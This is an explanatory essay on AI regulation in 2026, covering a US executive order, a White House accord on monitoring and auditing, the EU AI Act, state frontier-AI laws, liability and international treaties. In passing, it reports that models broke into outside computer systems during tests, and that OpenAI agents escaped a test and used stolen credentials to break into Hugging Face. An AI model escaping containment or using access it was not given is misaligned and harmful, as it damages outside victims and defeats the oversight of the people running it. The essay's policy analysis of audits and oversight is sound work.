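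The order sets no penalty for a developer who declines to take part, and it states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. It also covers a narrow range of harm. Even if every developer took part, a model's ability to help with biological weapons would go untested unless the government added tests that the order does not mention.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether participants could share those models with foreign governments. Classifying the tests makes sense, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models to pass. But because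 the rules of participation are also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is following them.

Conner nevertheless describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. A voluntary programme can be hard to refuse, especially when the government has other powers. In the same month as the order, American export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. A developer may therefore decide that cooperating is safer than refusing. That pressure could make the programme work better than its text suggests, but it also lets officials exert power without published rules or a clear route of appeal.

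### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The companies made broader promises on September 29, after several of them disclosed that models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the Trump administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which made commitments in 2023, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

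Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are not doing what their developers intend. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
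- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The promise about board oversight is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" hold a committee meeting by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

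An external auditor is a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments. But the companies can hire auditors a month before the standards have to exist, and they write those standards themselves. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor, give it little access and never receive a final report, and still meet the published deadlines.

A company that breaks the accord faces no formal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text mentions that laws may eventually make sense, but the threat of legislation is not very convincing under a president who opposes new rules. The signatories also disagree with the administration about how much the accord achieves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario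 Amodei, called it only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

| Scheme | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company assesses itself | Embarrassment, or expulsion in theory |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The institute, with a federal regulator behind it | An order to shut down |
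| 2023 White House commitments | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal evaluators, if the developer takes part | Nothing under the order |
| September 2026 accord | An auditor that the company hires, and its board | Bad publicity, if the public finds out |

The accord also covers harm to outsiders, since the victim of an AI agent's break-in may not be a customer who could switch to another developer. The developer suffers if the incident becomes public, so its incentive to be careful depends heavily on disclosure.

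### The dismissals at OpenAI

An external auditor needs employees to talk openly, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about whether they can. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

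Around the time of the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details.

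The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that what the company has said about the dismissals has discouraged others from disagreeing openly, and they urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

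The public evidence does not show who is right. To judge that, outsiders would need to see the policy and what the researchers shared. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, since a leak of security details or model designs could cause harm, and inviting an evaluator does not give every employee permission to share everything. But a company could use a confidentiality policy to punish someone for telling an evaluator something embarrassing.

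Whichever account is correct, other employees may become more careful about what they tell an auditor. A contract could reduce this problem by specifying in advance which staff may speak to the auditor, what they may share, and who decides disputed cases. The auditor could also tell the board committee about any restriction on its access. These terms would also protect the company's secrets, because employees would no longer have to guess what they may share.

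Internal safety teams have a similar weakness, because a company can fully staff one and still overrule it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The case for voluntary measures

The most obvious advantage of voluntary measures over law is speed. The accord's first deadlines came about three months after the signing, and most legislatures would need longer than that to define a frontier model. Companies can also apply the same practice in every country where they operate, without waiting for governments to agree. Voluntary measures can also outlast a change of government, as the 2023 commitments did when President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked.

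Voluntary practices also let companies try different methods before anyone knows which is best. Wang and colleagues note that a company free of legal penalties can concentrate on goals other than minimising its legal risk. This flexibility matters for testing AI models, because a rule that fixed today's methods might soon require obsolete tests. However, trying different methods is useful only if someone compares the results. If each company keeps its results secret, the others cannot learn from its mistakes.

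Some voluntary practices later become law. American guidelines included much of what the researchers at Asilomar had recommended, and California has made safety frameworks mandatory for the largest AI developers. The companies had already shown they could write such frameworks, which weakened any argument that the requirement was impossible to meet.

But a promise can also make a law seem unnecessary and give the public the false impression that a company has changed. Wang and colleagues propose reducing this danger by making each commitment precise about its goal and the evidence that would show success, and by aiming it at companies that can carry it out. Companies would also publish a report on what they had done, for example after six months. Wang and colleagues say that a set of 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent adopted some of these ideas.

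Voluntary practice can reasonably lead when careful companies gain customers, as when an AI agent completes its work without deleting files, or when nobody yet knows what a good rule would require. It is poorly suited to lead against harms that mostly affect outsiders and that companies can hide. In cases between these, a government can accept a promise for a limited period and say in advance what evidence would lead it to legislate. For the 2026 accord, that evidence would have to include the auditors' findings, which the published deadlines do not oblige any company to release.

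## Choosing a form of domestic regulation

Domestic rules can take many forms, and each works only under certain conditions. One form is a law that requires companies to release an auditor's findings. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

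| Form | What the law does | AI example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Makes whoever causes a harm pay for it | Damages after an agent deletes a customer's files | A victim who can trace the harm, and an injurer who can pay |
| Ban | Forbids a use or a product | The EU's ban on social scoring | A use that officials can define and recognise |
| Required method | Prescribes a precaution | Watermarks on generated images | A precaution that works for every company |
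| Required result | Sets a limit and leaves the method open | A maximum error rate for facial recognition | A reliable measurement |
| Required management plan | Makes a company analyse its risks and follow its own plan | A frontier AI framework | Someone who can tell a good plan from a bad one |
| Disclosure | Makes a company publish information | A report on a model's safety tests | Information that exists, and readers who can act on it |
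| Registration | Makes a company or a model known to the government | Developers' annual filings in Illinois | A threshold that covers the right models |
| Licensing | Forbids an activity without permission | Permission to release a frontier model (a proposal) | An agreed standard for granting permission |
| Audit | Makes someone check compliance | The annual audits in Illinois | A competent and independent auditor |

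A single rule may combine several forms of regulation. The EU's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent also covers general image generators, but only if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. That part of the ban works like a rule that requires a result.

### Methods, results and management plans

A regulator can require a company to make plans for its work, use particular methods to carry it out, or achieve particular results in how it affects other people. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, suggest choosing among these requirements based on how similar the companies are and whether the regulator can measure the results at a reasonable cost.

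| | The regulator can measure the result | The regulator cannot measure the result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are similar | Required results or required methods | Required methods |
| Companies differ | Required results | Required management plans |

If companies are alike, one precaution will probably suit them all. If regulators can measure the result, they can let each company decide how to achieve it. When neither is true, regulators can still require each company to study its own risks and act on what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation.

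One of their examples is food safety. Inspectors cannot find most harmful bacteria by looking at finished food, and fish processors and slaughterhouses face different dangers. American rules from the 1990s therefore make each plant identify the points where contamination could occur and set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. The plant then monitors those points and keeps records for inspectors.

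Requiring specific results works for facial recognition errors, because a tester can count them. The risk that a frontier model will contribute to a catastrophe is much harder to measure, and the best precautions may change within months, so requiring management plans is a reasonable choice. Requiring specific methods may still make sense where experts already agree on basic precautions, such as protecting model weights from theft.

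The main weakness of management plans is that a company can write a good one and ignore it. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, another of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, requires factories to plan how to use less of them but not to carry out the plan. California's SB 53 is stricter because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but this gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. SB 53 also sets no limit on risk, so a developer could comply by following a plan that allows too much of it.

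### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

For each of these four proposals, Guha and colleagues ask whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether a government could run the scheme. Government capacity is a problem for all four, since fewer than 1 per cent of people who completed AI doctorates in 2022 went into public service.

*Disclosure* fails if the law demands information that nobody has. American federal guidelines on algorithmic impact assessments ask developers to outline a project's potential effects, which they may be unable to predict. A law could also require an explanation for every decision a system makes, but researchers disagree about how to produce or even judge such explanations. Asking what a company has done, such as which tests it ran, is more practical, but somebody still has to check the answers. Guha and colleagues cite a study of accounting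 rules which found that the benefits of disclosure were concentrated in places that had also strengthened enforcement.

*Registration* fails if the threshold does not correspond to risk. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10^26 calculations. But Guha and colleagues cite researchers who used a much smaller drug-discovery model to generate 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX, in under six hours. A register of the largest models would not have included that model.

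Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, replies that a register of frontier models is meant to give the government non-public information about what companies are building, and does not have to identify which models are dangerous. Developers would confidentially report a model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check whether a person may work in the country. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend the registration and buyers would have to stop using the model.

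Hadfield's reply makes a convincing case for gathering information. The power to switch off a model is less certain because it depends on buyers obeying the law. A hospital would stop using a suspended model, but a criminal would keep using a downloaded copy.

*Licensing* fails if nobody can specify what a model must do to qualify for a licence. A driving examiner knows what a driver will use the licence for, but customers may use a general-purpose model for anything from writing poetry to getting advice on surgery. Guha and colleagues think standards that apply regardless of use will be hard to define. Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition if smaller ones could not afford to apply.

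*Auditing* fails if the auditor is not independent. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Guha and colleagues recommend that the government explore ways to oversee private auditors, because no federal agency was well placed to do the audits itself. Hadfield proposes a regulatory market, in which private companies compete to provide regulatory services. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward leniency unless the government checked the providers' work.

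### The dispute over liability

Liability avoids several of these problems because no official has to decide in advance what a safe model looks like, which is a large part of Gabriel Weil's case for it. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of, and to keep looking as the technology changes. Weil favours strict liability for some AI harms, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. This matters because an outsider would find it very hard to show which step in training a model was careless.

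Weil would add punitive damages to the awards for smaller accidents with the same cause as a potential catastrophe, to deter developers that could not pay for the catastrophe itself. Suppose a type of failure causes 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm. If courts add $100 million to each award, the developer faces the full expected cost in amounts it may be able to pay. But the court has to estimate the ratio. If there are only 100 small accidents for each catastrophe, the correct addition is $1 billion.

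Schwarcz and Wolff, drawing on cybersecurity, are more sceptical. Many people expected insurers to improve computer security by charging careful customers less, but insurers had little reliable data on which precautions worked, and attackers kept changing their methods. A single flaw in popular software could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers of AI developers would face all three difficulties.

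The choice between liability and safety regulation depends partly on whether small accidents come before large ones and share their causes. AI agents that delete customers' files cause frequent, traceable losses, so courts and insurers can learn from experience, and liability can reasonably be the main tool. An engineered pathogen might cause a catastrophe without any earlier accident to sue over, so liability can support safety regulation in that case but cannot replace it.

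### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems into four tiers, mostly according to their use. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, summarise them:

- Unacceptable uses, such as social scoring, are illegal.
- High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and medical diagnosis, carry strict duties.
- Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must tell people that they are dealing with AI.
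- Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, have few duties or none.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The system must also pass an assessment before sale. This is mainly management-based regulation. It suits the high-risk tier because systems such as a credit-scoring program and a diagnostic tool have little in common, and no single measurement covers the harm from both.

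However, companies needed technical standards to tell them how to comply, and these were late. So were the national bodies that would assess the systems. The European Union gave both reasons when it postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans |
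| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | The ban on systems that make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside products that other safety laws cover |

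Therefore, even if the high-risk duties are well suited to preventing unfair rejections by hiring software, they will not help Europeans until December 2027, when companies have to start following them. Older laws against discrimination still apply.

The July amendments also address the conflict between privacy and measuring bias. They allow more companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The safeguards that already applied to providers of high-risk systems still apply.

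#### General-purpose models

Tiers based on use do not suit a model with thousands of uses, so lawmakers added separate duties after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, then assess and reduce "systemic risks". The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, which is a tenth of the American threshold.

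Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and The Next Web notes that refusing a request for information is enough to incur one. National authorities oversee most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

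The European Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and can use its formal powers if those fail, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that the Commission can make a promise from these discussions legally binding. This is a clear advantage over the White House accord. Providers may also sign a voluntary code of practice, and those that do not can expect more requests for information. Most of the relevant companies have signed, but Meta had not when Christoph wrote in May 2026.

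Christoph doubts that the office has enough staff. One report recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Few independent experts can test a frontier model. The Commission's enforcement of its law on large online platforms is a mildly encouraging precedent. The Commission opened cases against major companies within months. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says platforms began to take the law more seriously. Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

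### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws on frontier models resemble one another, and all concentrate on catastrophes.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
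| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 combines a management plan with disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights and decides whether to release a model. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which outsiders would otherwise have little chance of learning about.

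However, the law has a significant gap. According to AGORA's copy of the text, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then it may be too late to warn anyone. A developer could therefore comply fully without telling the state about a theft that later makes a catastrophe possible.

California had considered stronger rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the law with an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required annual audits and allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power, or 30 per cent for repeated violations. An early draft of SB 53 also included audits, but delayed them until 2030 to let the new AI auditing industry grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final version dropped the audits. Amendments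 also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

Illinois has required audits two years earlier than that draft would have. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The auditor must understand frontier safety, explain every departure from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. Illinois can also charge large developers the cost of running the scheme, which helps with the shortage of public money and expertise.

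These audits check whether a developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. They do not establish that the framework is good enough, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. The developer also chooses the auditor, so the problem of independence remains. Publishing the report helps somewhat, because other experts can criticise a careless audit, although they will see only the redacted version.

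### Fines and the chance of detection

A fine's deterrent effect depends on the size of the company as well as the chance of detection. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue and a 10 per cent chance of being caught, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, or 0.02 per cent of revenue. A fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $15 million, with an expected cost of $1.5 million, or 0.3 per cent of revenue.

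The gap grows with the company's revenue. At $50 billion in revenue, the expected cost of a $1 million fine is 0.0002 per cent of revenue, while that of the 3 per cent fine is still 0.3 per cent. A fixed cap therefore deters the richest developers least. Both figures assume the maximum fine, and regulators may impose less. California's penalties also apply to each violation, so a company that broke several rules could pay more than $1 million.

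This simple calculation gives the fine and the chance of detection equal weight. Detection usually matters more in practice, because a company that is caught loses more than the fine. It may also lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw a product. If p is the chance of detection, F the fine and L these other losses, the expected cost of breaking the rule is

p × (F + L)

Suppose a company caught breaking a rule would pay a $1 million fine and lose another $4 million in other ways, while complying would cost $800,000. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, breaking the rule costs $500,000 on average, so the company breaks it. Doubling the fine raises that average only to $600,000. Doubling the chance of detection raises it to $1 million, which makes complying cheaper.

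There are also psychological and financial reasons to raise the chance of detection rather than the size of fines. Managers may treat a small chance of punishment as zero, or expect to have left before any fine arrives. Raising a fine beyond what the company can pay has no further effect. Detection also lets officials stop the harm, whereas a fine that is never imposed does not protect people already in danger. The research behind the general claim that certainty of punishment deters more than severity is largely about individual criminals, so it is weaker evidence about companies.

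Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections make violations more likely to be detected. If an annual audit in Illinois caught half of all violations, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. SB 53 protects employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But SB 53 does not specifically protect reports to a private evaluator such as METR, which was central to the dispute at OpenAI.

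### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption means federal law overrides state law. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August 2026 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*), so states set many of the binding rules. In 2025, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein.

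Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow dozens of different laws. This is a serious concern for a small company that sells software nationwide, but less so for frontier developers, because the three state laws that apply to them are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have in effect created a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of these states. Opponents argue that removing state laws before Congress passes a replacement would leave people with less protection.

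Congress has struggled to settle whether federal law should pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since then. The group is right that a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Its claim about agencies is less certain, because an agency's rules can override state law if Congress has given the agency the power to make them.

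In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a freeze on state laws about AI development, along with audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

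Audits twice a year would be more frequent than those in Illinois, so trading the state laws for them could reduce catastrophic risk if the audits were rigorous and began before the state laws lapsed. But they would do little for a person harmed by biased software, whose protection would depend heavily on whether courts read "AI development" narrowly or used the term to block consumer protections as well.

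SB 53 offers a less drastic way to reduce duplication. It lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own rule, if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer would then follow one set of reporting requirements, and the state's rule would still apply if Congress passed nothing.

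## Deciding whether an international agreement is needed

A country can regulate any company that sells AI to its residents, wherever the company is based, but it cannot make a foreign government test a dangerous model before release or arrest the people who misuse it. Some harms therefore need an agreement between states. Because agreements can take years to negotiate and reluctant governments often weaken the terms, it makes sense to ask first what an agreement would add to what each country can do alone.

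### Four reasons to cooperate

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, use four factors to answer that question:

- *Cross-border externalities.* One country's choices affect people elsewhere. If a developer releases an open-weight model that helps criminals attack computers, most of the victims may live abroad.
- *Regulatory arbitrage.* Companies move to places with weaker rules. A cloud provider could avoid identity checks on its customers by moving its data centres.
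- *Uneven governance capacity.* Some governments lack the staff and equipment to test a model and would benefit from other countries' results.
- *Interoperability.* Some rules and tools work better if they are compatible. A record of where a picture came from is of little use abroad if foreign software cannot read it.

Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine areas of policy. They found strong benefits from international cooperation in overseeing providers of computing power, recording the origin of content, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, and setting risk management procedures. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution, and bias mitigation.

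The four factors suggest why bias scores lower. When hiring software rejects qualified applicants, most of the harm stays in the country where the employer uses it. That country can regulate the employer, which cannot easily move its jobs abroad to escape the rules. Countries can also reach similar results with different rules, as the Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) argues, using bias as one example. Some governments lack the expertise to test for bias, and a model trained mainly on Western data may work badly elsewhere, but countries can share test methods without a treaty.

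Chip distribution is a harder case. The externalities are large, since a model trained on advanced chips can affect people anywhere, but a few countries control the supply and can restrict it without a global agreement. Governments' aims also conflict, since an exporter may want to keep chips from a rival that wants guaranteed access. It is therefore much easier for exporters to cooperate with each other than to reach an agreement that includes their rivals, which probably helps explain the score.

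These findings concern the benefits of cooperation, so a government still has to judge whether other states will agree. They also concern policy areas rather than harms. For example, a common format for marking synthetic images scores well because images cross borders, but a careful deceiver could still remove the mark. If a measure does not reduce the harm in one country, a treaty would only extend a poorly matched measure to others.

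### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

Even when every country would benefit from cooperation, the number that must take part varies. In Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes three types of problem involving public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them.

One country can solve a *best-effort* problem for everyone, for example by deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth. A *weakest-link* problem requires every country to succeed. Smallpox would have survived if health workers had failed to contain the last naturally spreading case, in Somalia in 1977. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate the disease if it had to try today. In a *total-effort* problem, such as climate change, the result depends on all countries' combined efforts.

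AI produces problems of all three types. If one country's researchers find a way to repair a common software flaw automatically, they can give the method to everyone. Keeping a dangerous model's weights secret is a weakest-link problem, because one leak makes them available everywhere. Online fraud is closer to a total-effort problem, since each country that shuts down some criminal groups reduces the total amount of fraud.

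The difference matters a great deal when compliance is imperfect. Suppose ten states sign an agreement and each complies with probability 95 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

A weakest-link agreement would therefore fail 40 per cent of the time. A total-effort agreement with the same members would still deliver about 95 per cent of its intended benefit on average, if the states contribute equally.

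| States that must comply | Chance that all comply | Average share that comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 10 | 60 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 50 | 8 per cent | 95 per cent |

To have a 95 per cent chance that all ten states comply, each would need to be about 99.5 per cent reliable. A best-effort problem requires only one state to succeed. If each of ten states had a 30 per cent chance of developing a defence, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 97 per cent. States may still fail to try. *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, points out that leaders would rather have another country pay, so best-effort goods tend to be undersupplied without coordination.

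Real states do not act independently. One state's cheating may persuade others to leave, and a shared fear of disaster may keep them all in. If all ten always made the same choice, a weakest-link agreement would succeed 95 per cent of the time, but a total-effort agreement would have a 5 per cent chance of achieving nothing. The 60 per cent figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. Still, it shows why a weakest-link agreement should include every state able to cause the harm but should not depend on any others.

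### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto did not

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out gases that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average in 2008–12. Both dealt with pollution that no country could stop alone. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that such a treaty must simultaneously get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to make substantial changes.

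Kyoto did none of them. The United States never ratified it, and China and India joined without having to reduce their emissions. Canada had to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 30 per cent above that target. Even with full membership and perfect compliance, global emissions would have kept rising.

Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was also weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel the penalty. It could also miss the next target and postpone the penalty again.

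The Montreal Protocol gave countries better reasons to cooperate. Its members agreed not to trade in the banned gases, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. This threat persuaded others to join, so members never had to carry it out. Rich countries paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The cuts were permanent, and members adjusted or amended the treaty seven times in its first 11 years.

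Ozone was also an easier problem. Replacing the gases was fairly cheap, every country suffered from the damage, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the substitutes. Barrett acknowledges these advantages but thinks the treaty's design made a huge difference too. The comparison cannot show how much of Montreal's success came from its design and how much from the easier problem.

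A punishment is most believable when the country imposing it would gain from imposing it. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization later ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones began. But Barrett warns that adding penalties to a treaty can backfire, because governments that expect punishment may insist on weaker obligations.

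Members of an AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol by selling advanced chips only to each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on existing export controls. Countries that have to import their chips would have a strong incentive to join, but those that can make their own would have little. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, the chip supply chain is gradually splitting into one system led by the United States and its allies and another led by China. China will therefore have less reason to join as its chips improve.

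Members could also reward countries for joining. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries without frontier developers will demand a share of AI's benefits before they join. Subsidised access to computing power could serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's fund.

### From declaration to inspected treaty

States can cooperate without signing a treaty, and weaker arrangements are quicker to agree on. The amount of verification an agreement needs depends largely on what an honest member would lose if another cheated.

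| Form | What states promise | What they need to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Shared aims | Little, though public reports help |
| Technical cooperation | Common tests and incident reports | That the methods are comparable and reports are accurate |
| Binding treaty without inspections | To pass or apply certain laws | Published laws, reports and court decisions |
| Inspected treaty | To limit or stop an activity | Declared sites, on-site checks, and a way to find undeclared ones |

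If two countries agree on a format for image records and one ignores it, the other loses very little. But if they agree to stop training more powerful models and one continues in secret, the other may lose a military advantage it cannot recover. The second agreement is unlikely to last unless each side can detect cheating early enough to respond.

How early inspectors must detect a training run that breaks a treaty depends on how many chips it uses. Suppose the treaty limits training runs to 10^26 calculations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. With 100,000 chips, a run of that size would take 29 days, so an annual inspection could easily miss it. With 10,000 chips, it would take more than nine months, but a smaller site is easier to hide.

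Belfield proposes that governments require reports on data centre use, and possibly approval before large training runs. An International AI Agency would then monitor and harmonise these national rules. Components built into chips could help by recording large runs between inspections. But the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI governance found no existing initiative covering this kind of verification. Inspectors would also need a way to find undeclared chips.

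### The instruments that exist

The world's first binding AI treaty deals with human rights. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The 21 signatories include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed that only the European Union had ratified it, so it was not yet in force.

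Even then, ratification may not change much. Each party has to address risks from private companies but can choose how. The European Union declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act. Much of the protection for Europeans therefore comes from a domestic law that would exist anyway. The convention could add more protection in a country that ratified it and had no such law.

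Other international documents have more supporters and weaker obligations. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) notes that 193 countries adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It is not legally binding and is addressed mainly to governments. Barrett describes a similar pattern in climate policy. Nearly every country joined the United Nations climate convention that preceded Kyoto, and all complied, because it did not require anyone to reduce emissions.

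#### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies and described the declaration as still open to others. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added. It also listed nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

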